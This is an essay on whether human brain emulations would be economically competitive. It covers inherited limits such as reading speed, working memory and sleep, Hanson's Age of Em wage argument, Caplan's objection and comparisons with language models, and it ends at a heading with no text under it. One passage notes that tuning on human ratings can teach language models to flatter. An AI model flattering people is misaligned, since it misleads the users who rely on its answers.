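# Human cognitive limits in brain emulations and what they would cost economically

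## What a brain emulation would inherit from its brain

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model with the same cells and connections, and attach the model to a robotic or virtual body. If it worked, the model would have the person's childhood memories, work skills and temperament, and it could hold down a job.

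Researchers dispute how well a brain emulation would compete with other kinds of software as a worker. An employer could copy a good emulated worker at will, but every copy would read at a human pace, keep only a few things in mind at once, tire, and explain itself in words. These limits might make it worse value than machine-learning systems. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim about what an emulation could do is an inference from the psychology of living people, from economics or from computing.

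### How an emulation differs from a trained network

The main machine-learning rival to brain emulation today is the language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding them. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually then train the network on worked examples and on tasks whose results someone can grade, and after that they stop changing the weights.

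To run the model, an operator loads the trained weights onto chips, supplies a text, and computes the reply piece by piece. Any number of machines can hold the same weights, and one machine can serve many conversations at once, so the developer pays for training once and after that pays only for running. The running instances share all their training but none of each other's conversations. Each works from its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, and the conversation leaves the weights unchanged. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) roughly estimated that OpenAI already had enough chips to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though at that time only on a narrow set of tasks.

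Like a language model, an emulation would be expensive to create, in this case by scanning a brain, but could then be run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Cheap copying is therefore an advantage over human workers but not over language models. Emulations differ from language models in where their contents come from.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation does this by carrying out the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked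 about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

An emulation would have human limits, such as a short memory and a need for sleep, because it copies the brain mechanisms that cause them. A network trained on a person's writing need not have these limits, because it can learn to produce similar writing without copying how the person's brain works.

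The label "digital twin" can hide this difference. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Even if the model proves useful, it would count as a simulation under the definition above and would not emulate any particular person.

### How far off emulations are

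In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, lists what he thinks any real emulation must contain: a wiring diagram of the neurons, some of the other cell types and chemical systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes that activity makes in the wiring. No existing model has all of them. The last matters most for employment, because a human emulation without it could not learn anything new about its job. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, that makes a simulated body walk, turn and groom itself. According to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, the model cannot form a memory because it has no rules for changing its own connections.

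A wiring diagram does not seem to be enough either. Biologists have long had a complete one for the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody has managed to emulate the worm's brain activity, as the researcher Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Deng's colleague Jeffrey Brown adds that the field has no agreed standard for how much detail is good enough. The nearest attempt at human scale that Schons found is a 2024 Fudan University simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing, and the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan.

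Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median answers were a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075 and an even chance by about 2125. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), which reports on the same project, also gives an estimate of a few decades.

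Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because engineers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would presumably still have the limits common to all people, but it would lack any particular person's professional skill. Employers would mostly be paying for that skill, so the economic arguments generally assume that engineers can copy a particular expert, which is harder.

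Other human-level AI would probably already exist when emulations arrived. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence at 1 percent (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016).

### What software adds and what it leaves alone

The fullest account of emulations as workers comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who calls them "ems". *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that operators can do three things with an emulation that they cannot do with a person.

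An emulation can be copied by loading its state into blank hardware. The copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits, and the two diverge from that moment. The state can also be saved as a snapshot, from which any number of identical copies can start. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store a snapshot at least every five subjective minutes, meaning minutes as the emulation experiences them, however long they take on the clock outside. Copying and saving allow an employer to train one worker and then start thousands who already know the job. They also allow short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", that begin at the start of one task or working day and end or retire when it is over.

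The remaining power is control over how fast an emulation runs. Its speed-up is the number of subjective hours it lives through per hour of outside time. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would live through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours of outside time.

Hanson's emulations have the same mental habits as the people they were copied from. He thinks engineers could make only a limited set of useful tweaks, because they would be copying a brain they still understood poorly. An emulation would keep the original's eyesight and hearing, in the sense that the same brain areas would interpret input from a camera or a virtual world. Its memories would fade, its attention would wander, and it would think and talk in the original's native language.

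Hanson expects emulations to be free of physical hunger, sickness and exhaustion. Even so, he imagines them working perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, which is long by human standards but still only half the day. They may also still need sleep, because that need may come partly from the brain's chemistry and partly from the way brains store what they have learned, and a faithful copy would presumably reproduce both.

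Motives are less certain to carry over. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* says it is fairly likely that an emulation would start with motives like those of its original, but doubts whether they would last in so strange an environment. An employer might get the ambition that made someone worth scanning along with that person's capacity to get bored, and either could change after a few subjective years of the same task.

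### Four kinds of limit

The inherited limits behave differently when an emulation runs faster, so it helps to sort them by that test.

A rate limit, such as reading, speaking or typing speed, restricts how much the emulation gets done per subjective hour. A capacity limit restricts how much it can hold or attend to at once. The main one is working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind and use at one moment.

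Lost hours are subjective hours that someone pays for and gets little or nothing from. They include sleep, breaks, and hours when a worker is less productive because of tiredness or boredom. Finally, there are limits on passing knowledge between minds. People learn from each other through words, demonstration and practice, so two copies that separate on Monday can't simply absorb what the other has learned by Friday.

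Here is what a speed-up of 1,000 would do to an example of each.

| Limit | Example | By the outside clock | For the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Reading a ten-hour book | 36 seconds | Still ten hours |
| Capacity limit | Seeing how twelve parts of a plan fit together when only four fit in mind | Still four at a time | Still four at a time |
| Lost hours | Eight hours of sleep | 29 seconds | Still a third of the day |
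| Passing knowledge | A two-hour briefing between copies at the same speed | 7 seconds | Still two hours for everyone present |

For someone waiting outside, the speed-up nearly eliminates the time the emulation spends reading and sleeping, and it shortens the briefing if both sides run fast. It doesn't enlarge the emulation's working memory. The emulation can work around that limit by writing things down and going through them in pieces, and the speed-up shortens the extra hours this takes. It is less clear whether working in pieces leads to the same insight as holding everything in mind at once, and the answer probably varies by task.

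Nothing has changed in the right-hand column, which matters more for costs because an operator pays for hardware according to how much thinking it does.

### The cost of a useful hour

An inherited limit is an economic handicap to the extent that it raises the price of finished work. A simple formula expresses this:

cost per useful hour = cost per subjective hour × hours run ÷ (hours worked × average productivity)

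Hours run are all the subjective hours the emulation is switched on, asleep or awake, and hours worked are those it spends on the job. Average productivity is output per hour worked, as a fraction of the output in a benchmark hour. If the benchmark is the same person's best hour, the formula counts only lost hours. Also counting a limit such as slow reading or a small working memory requires a benchmark hour from the same mind without that limit.

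The handicap is the cost per useful hour divided by the cost per subjective hour. Suppose an emulation runs for 24 subjective hours, works for 12 of them, as Hanson guesses, and averages 80 percent of its best. Its handicap is 24 ÷ (12 × 0.8), or 2.5. If the operator instead starts a rested copy each morning and ends it after 12 hours of work, the handicap is 12 ÷ (12 × 0.8), or 1.25, which halves the cost per useful hour. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies reduce costs by a factor of two or three, but the operator loses whatever the copy would have learned from the task.

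Rate limits lower an emulation's productivity. If an emulation spends 30 percent of its working time reading, the same mind with instant reading would finish an hour of that work in 0.7 hours, so the emulation's relative productivity is 0.7 and its handicap is about 1.4. This probably understates the loss, since a mind that could read instantly would take on different work, such as reading an entire literature.

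There is little evidence about the starting price. Forty-one forecasters on Metaculus, answering *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, gave a central estimate of about $5,300 per subjective hour, with a range from $90 to $236,000. A handicap of 2.5 would raise the central estimate to roughly $13,000 per useful hour. The forecast range spans a factor of more than 2,000, so the hardware price is far more uncertain than any plausible number of lost hours. Hardware tends to get cheaper, but the handicap would still multiply the lower price. Even with a handicap of 2.5, an emulation would get the job if the rival software cost three times as much for the same work or could not do it.

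Hanson assumes that the cost of the hardware rises roughly in proportion to an emulation's speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. Under this assumption, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed in that range. At 1,000 times human speed, for example, the hardware costs about 1,000 times as much per outside hour, but the emulation lives through 1,000 subjective hours in that time. A working year of 2,000 subjective hours therefore costs about the same whether it takes 2,000 outside hours or two.

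A faster emulation gives the buyer the same thinking sooner, which can be worth a great deal to a firm racing a competitor and very little to one processing routine claims. If costs rose a little faster than speed, say as speed to the power 1.2, a thousandfold speed-up would make each subjective hour about four times as expensive. There is some reason to expect such a penalty, since according to Schons, message traffic between processors was mainly what slowed the Fudan simulation.

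## The case that emulations would win most jobs anyway

An emulation loses a job because of a handicap only if a competitor without that handicap can do the same work. Hanson expects that no such competitor would exist for a long time. In his scenario, emulations compete with ordinary people and other emulations, all of whom read slowly, forget things and lose concentration. The successful emulations are cheaper than the people and more skilled than most other emulations.

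### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson made this argument long before *The Age of Em*. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compared emulation to moving an old program onto a new kind of computer. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, if they know the language it was written in. For a brain, that would mean knowing how small units such as cells and synapses behave. Designing an artificial intelligence is more like writing the program from scratch, and nine years of AI research had given Hanson the impression that this might be one of the hardest design tasks. If so, computers as powerful as a brain could be on sale well before anyone knew how to program one to think like a person.

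Hanson expected other software and machines to beat people at many specific tasks and to help people get much more done. His argument requires only that a substantial fall in the supply of human labour would still cause a substantial fall in output. As long as that holds, employers will keep paying for human labour, and any machine that can supply it could earn a lot of money.

### How copying pushes wages down

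Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to lend the price of the hardware for a copy, who would start life in debt. She agrees if a contract lawyer's wages would cover the repayments and leave enough for a life she thinks worth living. She keeps agreeing to more copies until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the lowest she would accept.

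Most emulated lawyers might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones are enough, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up. In the end there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same woman.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people whose emulations compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive originals. These people would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state or Olympic gold medallists, and he expects them to be smart, gritty, conscientious and, on average, early risers.

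This selection would act partly on the inherited limits. Suppose two equally skilled lawyers have been emulated, and one tires less than the other. A useful hour of her work costs twice as much as a subjective hour, compared with 2.5 times as much for the other lawyer, so her finished work costs a fifth less. A living lawyer with this advantage would just be busier, but employers could copy the emulated one without limit, so her copies could do all the legal work. Competition would therefore favour emulations near the top of the human range in stamina, reading speed and memory. It could not take them beyond that range without changes to the brain itself.

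Every emulation shares the remaining limits. These limits make finished work more expensive for all buyers and leave the economy poorer than it would be with faster readers, but they don't move jobs from one emulation to another. They don't help ordinary people compete with emulations either, because ordinary people have the same limits and also need food and housing.

### Paying for training once

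An emulation could be trained once and then copied, so the expense of training it would be a one-off. This matters because slow learning looks like one of the more expensive limits emulations would inherit from people. Ten subjective years of legal training take about 88,000 hours, counting nights and weekends, which is about five minutes per copy if a million copies are made.

Hanson expected the emulation business to resemble software publishing, with high initial costs that sellers recover by charging more than it costs to run another copy. The first emulations would not need to cover every occupation, because an investor could lend one the money to learn a missing trade if that trade paid well enough.

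There are two complications. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that every job is a bit different, and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. An employer can buy a lawyer who already knows contract law, but each copy still has to get to know its own client, no faster per subjective hour than a human would. Minds also seem to get less flexible with experience. In Hanson's book, an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries and has to retire. Operators could start again from an earlier snapshot, but they would lose whatever the emulation had learned since.

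### Why an operator might leave the human parts in

Such fierce competition would give operators a reason to remove anything that didn't help with the work. In his review of the book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expected operators to do this with drugs and crude brain alterations, until the emulations resembled humans only in outline.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that many traits that look wasteful help make people productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander neglect the task at hand, but they also notice problems and opportunities that nobody had asked about. Workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who also look after their working relationships. Hanson added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job,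 was the sort of person employers would want to copy, largely unchanged.

Hanson (2016) also doubted that engineers could separate the useful parts of a brain from the rest. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, on a mailing list, he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that exists only as tangled machine code, with no readable source. He thought it would be very hard to extract a clean, generic accounting system from such software, and harder still to extract a generic worker from a brain.

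Hanson's argument is a good reason to be careful about removing limits, but a weaker reason to think that they are all useful. Breaks and daydreaming may well be useful, but it is hard to see what an employer gains from a worker who can keep only about four things in mind. Evolution may have kept working memory small because a larger one would have used too much energy, which would matter less on a computer. Hanson's argument applies to such a limit only in that engineers might not know how to remove it safely.

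### Caplan's objection

In June 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, objected that the book implicitly assumes emulations would be as human as we are. He asked why, if only a tiny hand-picked group is to be copied, it would not consist of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Most of what Hanson had inferred from ordinary human behaviour would then be wrong. Caplan also concluded that emulations would in practice differ only modestly from other AI. The following month Caplan (2016) added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance.

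In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers, but noted that people have already varied a lot in these traits. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people now. He thought the best analogy for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive. Fear of pain does not motivate those people, and research on motivation suggests that it works only for routine physical labour.

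Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives.

Caplan and Hanson then tried to settle how much of the book depended on the point. Caplan checked 23 quotations from randomly chosen pages and judged the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four aside as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan couldn't judge, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from the assumption that emulations would be robot-like, and without them the figure fell to 31 percent. Hanson asked for any study that found robot-like workers to be the most productive in modern jobs. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he read up on the economics of slavery after Caplan pointed to that literature, and found no support for the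 claim.

Hanson has the better evidence on creative and managerial work, but its weakness is that today's most productive people had to compete for their positions, which takes ambition and some self-promotion. An emulation whose employer chose it, trained it and gave it a job would need less of both. So employers might well prefer people who are brilliant and unusually obedient, even if few such people are famous now.

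Whether Caplan is right matters little for the question of cognitive limits, because even the humblest workaholic reads no faster than anyone else and has no more working memory. If he is right, operators would lose fewer hours to boredom and spend less on pay, so emulations would be cheaper and win more jobs from people.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

The argument so far assumes that no other software can do the work, an assumption *The Age of Em* states openly. Judging by the rate of progress in other kinds of AI, Hanson expected the field to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when emulations arrived, which would leave a substantial era of high demand for them. In 1994 he had written that this era would end with either human-level AI at a competitive hardware cost or enough understanding of the brain to modify it substantially.

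Few forecasters would grant the premise now, to judge by the 1 percent chance that those on Metaculus gave emulation of getting there first.

About three years after the book, Hanson published a defence that assumes less. He argued that an old technology survives when the advantage of the new one varies a lot from one use to another. Asphalt almost entirely replaced gravel on busy roads, but people still walk despite cars and trains. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected brains to keep some of it for a long time if they could be moved off biological hardware, which hardly improves and is their one disadvantage across all tasks. Emulation would put brain software on the same machines as its rivals. Emulations might even take back jobs that people had already lost to computers.

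He gave two further reasons. First, brain software is highly integrated, whereas engineers build other software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write but also quicker to become obsolete. Second, he thought it very unlikely that a single team would discover a few key insights that let it build a system better than everything else at nearly all mental tasks. In the book he had expected his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 5 percent of possible futures, and in the post he raised this to 80 percent.

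Along with that increase, Hanson lowered his standard for relevance. He now counted the scenario as fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared, which is far short of winning most jobs.

Language models pose a problem for this defence. A study by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT supports Hanson's claim that no single team would suddenly pull far ahead on everything. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that they examined thousands of tasks from across the US economy and found AI improving steadily rather than in sudden surges. But the defence also requires uneven improvement, so that there are still well-paid tasks AI can't do. A general model that gets steadily better at thousands of tasks could leave very few such tasks, even without a sudden jump.

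### What Hanson has said since language models

Hanson does not appear to have withdrawn the scenario. He compared emulations with language models in *Is AGI Far?* (2024), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The interview's outline includes a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. In 2026 he gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

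In his February 2026 post *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson wrote that recent events had not taught us much more about the social impact of AI. He then repeated the old wage argument, but focused on AI rather than emulations. He argued that factories can expand the population of "AIs (and ems)" very fast, so once AIs can replace most human labour, wages should fall to what it costs to keep an AI running, well below what a person needs to live. He gave no date for either technology.

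The substitution is easy to make because the wage argument applies to anything that investors can copy and that does the job, whether or not it is human. The argument implies that wages will fall to the running cost of the cheapest adequate worker, whatever kind of worker that is.

### When the rivals have different limits

Without the premise about AI, the limits matter a great deal, and low wages make them matter more. A person who works half as fast as a colleague can keep a job by accepting half the pay, but an emulation that earns little more than its hardware rent can take almost no pay cut and still cover that rent.

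Economists often point out that a worker who is worse at everything can still find work, because the better worker's time is limited and best spent on other tasks. This protects emulations less than it protects people. Nobody can use a living brain to run a language model, but if emulations and their rivals run on the same chips, as Hanson's defence supposes, the owner of the chips can run whichever earns more. Specialised emulation hardware would delay the switch to a more profitable rival only until the owner next bought equipment.

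Emulations could still win most jobs if AI stayed poor, or very expensive, at some large class of work, perhaps learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience. A small handicap would also help. If rested copies recover most of the lost hours, and written notes compensate for most of the effects of a small working memory, finished work might cost only two or three times what it would from the same mind without these limits. A moderate advantage in skill or hardware cost could offset that difference.

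Emulations would not win most jobs if other software could match the best people at nearly everything for less money. Their limits in reading alone could also lose them most jobs, if professional work involves so much reading that rival software could do it with a hundredth of the computing. If copies of an emulation can't combine what they learn on the job and rival software can, the software's advantage would grow with every month of experience. Editing the limits out of the emulated brains might remove that advantage, but by Hanson's own account, engineers who understood brains well enough to do that would already have ended the era of emulations.

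## The case that purpose-built AI would outclass them

The opposite view is that other software would do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than emulations, from the day the first emulation ran. Someone who needs a bookkeeper can train a system to keep books. A copied brain could do the same job, but it includes much that bookkeeping does not need, and the owner has to pay to run all of it.

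### Why a brain makes an expensive office worker

The computer scientist Misha Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, calls this surplus the brain's "legacy code". Evolution favoured brains that kept their owners alive, not brains suited to writing reports or software. People are flexible enough to learn arithmetic, which no other species can do, but they are poor calculators. Belkin thinks using an emulation to write code would make as little sense as using a human brain for long division.

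Chemistry and wiring limited what evolution could build. Nerve signals travel far more slowly than signals in a chip, even along fibres well insulated with myelin, a fatty coating that speeds them up. Chemistry and wiring also limited how the brain could learn. A training program can correct every weight in a neural network at once, whereas a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, changes mainly in response to the activity and chemicals around it. Some learning methods that work well on a computer were therefore probably never available to the brain.

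Much of what the brain does also has little to do with abstract work. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists abilities for which psychologists have proposed specialised parts of the mind. They include detecting cheats, recognising faces and relatives, disgust, fear, jealousy, language, number and a sense of direction. A bookkeeper needs language and number, but a faithful emulation of one has to run all of them.

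The human brain lacks other useful abilities. The visual system can tell that an object is blue whether the light on it is yellow or red. Sotala describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for a similar "sense" for computer code, which would recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, something people have to work out line by line.

The brain also seems to have many more connections than it needs to store what it has experienced. It has about 170 trillion synapses, and a thirty-year-old has lived for a little under a billion seconds, so there are about 180,000 synapses for each second of life. An engineer storing what an office worker knows would probably use far fewer connections. But the spare ones may help people learn so much from so little experience. If so, they would be an advantage in any job where examples are scarce.

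All this is good evidence that brains are not ideal for office work, but it doesn't show how far they fall short. People designed contracts, spreadsheets and programming languages for human minds, so modern work suits the brain better than the comparison with long division suggests. Training a language model is also inefficient, since it takes trillions of words.

### Why AI would probably not stall

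The case also depends on timing. If human-level AI comes first, as most forecasters expect, emulation would still require slow physical work. Technicians would have to grow lab neurons for one to three months until they mature, test their methods on a mouse, and then slice and image a human brain. Even with help from very capable AI, this would probably take at least six months and could easily take more than a year.

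AI would presumably keep improving in the meantime. It would be a strange coincidence if it levelled off at the ability that made the first emulation possible, or if the human brain were about the cheapest way to do mental work.

Purpose-built software can also adopt better algorithms for a task, which a faithful copy of a brain can't. Sotala cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. An emulation would benefit from faster chips and better ways of simulating neurons, but it would still plan production the way the original person did.

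A rough estimate, based on the memory needed to store the state of every synapse, puts the cost of running an emulation at human speed at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The same hardware could instead run something like a thousand copies of a leading language model. If that is even roughly right, the emulation's cognitive limits hardly affect the outcome, because it would be hundreds of times too expensive even without the 2.5-fold handicap they impose.

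The limits would matter again if engineers could make emulations much cheaper. One possible method is distillation, training a small neural network to respond as a larger system does. A distilled emulation might copy the next few seconds of a person's behaviour quite well, but it is much less clear that it would still resemble the person after months of new experience. To collect examples of behaviour over that period, engineers might have to run the full emulation for months.

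Distillation would not remove the limits either, because a model that accurately copied an emulation's behaviour would also read slowly and lose track of long arguments. If engineers trained those traits away, the result would be closer to a language model that had learned from one unusually detailed source.

### Sotala's "human handicaps"

Emulations would also inherit errors of reasoning, which Sotala groups under the heading "Human Handicaps". Some come from mental shortcuts. For example, people predicting how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far, and may overlook reasons for the growth to end. People who score higher on general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited mental resources cause some of these mistakes.

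People also tend to think of every mind in human terms, including a god's or a machine's, even when researchers tell them not to. Finally, Sotala cites a theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that are socially useful, whether or not they are true. For example, someone who sincerely overrates their chances of success may find it easier to win allies.

Sotala compares living people with digital minds, which include both emulations (which Sotala calls "uploads") and AI. An employer choosing between an emulation and AI would care only about the handicaps that one has and the other lacks. At first sight, every handicap on the list seems to be of this kind. Sotala writes that an upload might try to modify itself to overcome its biases, whereas AI might never have them.

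The claim that purpose-built AI would outclass brain emulations was easier to believe in 2012, when AI with little or no resemblance to the human mind seemed likely. Language models learn from human writing and can pick up its errors. Developers also tune them using people's ratings of their answers, which can teach them to flatter, a tendency similar to the human habit of believing whatever wins friends.

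Salespeople and therapists also lose little by treating other minds as human, because their clients are human. Sotala thought AI might start out without good models of human behaviour, which would have given emulations an advantage in these jobs. Language models have since learned a lot about people from text, so that advantage is probably smaller than it looked.

The list still favours AI on balance. A developer who finds a bias in a language model can train against it and measure the result, while an emulation's owner would have to alter a brain that nobody fully understands.

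### The view against the AI of 2026

Belkin's main evidence is that AI already does the work that fiction gave to emulations. In Sam Hughes's story *Lena* (2021), people run millions of copies of Miguel Acevedo, the first person to have his brain scanned and put online as a program. Emulated workers in the story operate vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin judges that current AI matches or exceeds them at many such tasks, but the jobs a fiction writer chose for a story are not a fair sample of the economy.

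Mathematics provides stronger evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

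The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. That rate is low, but a mathematician can spend months on one research problem, and the owner of an emulated mathematician would have to pay for those months on each of the 4,000 problems.

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI, though. A page or two is often enough to state a problem, the model needs nothing from the outside world, and other people or a computer program can check the proof. A hospital manager's decision has none of these features, and it may be years before anyone knows whether it was right.

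The evidence from software development is more mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported a more bullish assessment from the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help was large but only kept progress at its usual pace. The October figures are more informative than a general remark in an interview.

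The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much the humans did, and a sentence of guidance might count as steering. Still, it suggests that people contribute something even in a field where AI is very strong, perhaps an understanding of what a change is for. This is evidence of demand for human judgement, but living engineers can supply that. To get that work, emulations would have to be better at it than AI and cheaper than the engineers.

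AI is also less reliable than its best scores suggest. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

An employer assigning a long job would care more about the lower figure, because one error can spoil the result. The test probably overstates how often models make errors in ordinary work, since the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

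Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text. This counts slightly against the argument about surplus brain functions, because vision is something the brain evolved to do well. An emulation with human eyesight might be more dependable than today's models at inspecting a building site or reading a badly drawn diagram.

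These weaknesses would help emulations only if they lasted, and even the optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s. The fact that models need steering in 2026 is weak evidence about how capable they will be twenty or more years later, when an emulation would have to compete with them.

### Worse at most tasks, or left with none?

The claim that emulations would be worse than AI at most tasks is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that no task would be left for them. Belkin infers from AI's success at many of the tasks in fiction that there is unlikely ever to be economic demand for the abilities of simulated brains.

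The first claim looks very likely to be true by the time anyone could build an emulation. The second needs more support, because a worker who is worse at most things may still be better at a few.

The price gap partly supports this case. If an emulation costs hundreds of times as much as AI, companies won't use it for a routine task just because it is slightly better. They would use it only for tasks that AI can't do acceptably, or where a small improvement is worth a lot of money. A company deciding on a billion-dollar merger might well pay tens of thousands of dollars an hour for slightly better advice. But it could hire a living expert for much less, so it would consider an emulation only if the expert it wanted was dead or too busy.

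The gap could narrow if engineers found a much cheaper way to run emulations. The second claim would then depend on AI being better at every kind of work, which the evidence from 2026 doesn't establish. That evidence is strongest for work that someone can specify completely and check afterwards.

Even very good AI would leave one kind of demand unmet, because some buyers want a particular person's answer rather than the best available one.

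### Work that needs a particular person

Identity is the clearest case. Readers might want a dead novelist to finish a series. A language model trained on the earlier books could write a convincing last volume, perhaps a better one. But like the model trained on somebody's diary, it could only guess at plans the novelist never wrote down. Relatives who wanted to talk to someone they had lost might also reject a substitute.

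Other buyers might want a person's judgement. A government could copy an official it trusted and have the copies check the work of AI systems. A living official would be far cheaper, so this makes sense only if the official and other trusted people couldn't do all the checking, even with AI to help them. The gain would be even smaller if a copy could run only about five times faster than the official, as one might expect on current hardware.

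The copy might also deserve less trust than the official. If engineers made small errors in modelling how synapses change, the effect might resemble that of long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person with altered moods and judgement. Current scanning methods also destroy the brain, so the official would have to be dead already or willing to die.

Some researchers might want an emulation for its values. It would care about what its original cared about without anyone having to write those values down, so researchers could study it as a working example of human values or try to build a more capable system from it. But researchers can also interview and survey living people, and language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people have written. One person's values may also be unrepresentative, and they might not survive the changes needed to make an emulation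 much smarter.

The law might reserve some jobs for humans. Sotala suggests that it might treat an upload as the same person as before, in which case an emulated judge could perhaps still sit in court. The market for emulated judges would probably be small as long as living judges were available, and the public might not accept an emulated one.

Schons wants to use emulations to study the brain and its diseases. He thinks they would combine the realism of an actual nervous system with the freedom to manipulate a computer model. Scientists looking for a treatment for memory loss, for example, would want an emulation that forgets as people do, and a system with a better memory would be no use to them.

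In most of these uses, removing the limits would spoil the product. If a copy of a judge could keep a hundred facts in mind at once, it might reach different verdicts from the original. Anyone who wanted the original's verdict would therefore also have to pay for the judge's slow reading.

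## How fast an emulation could read and learn

The cost of a copied judge's slow reading depends on how fast people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. People read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. They read aloud at 183.

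For decades, psychologists repeated a higher figure, 300 words a minute, which Brysbaert traces to early experiments that used short or easy texts. In 1901 Huey timed twenty university students reading pages of an interesting novel and got averages of 321 and 355 words a minute. Tinker later gave students thirty-word paragraphs at primary-school level and had them mark a word that didn't fit the meaning. They read about 309 words a minute, but the test lasted less than two minutes. A similar ten-minute test with college-level paragraphs gave 212. An emulation's working day would be more like the ten-minute test, so 238 may be slightly too high for contracts and scientific papers.

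### Why a copy without eyes would still read slowly

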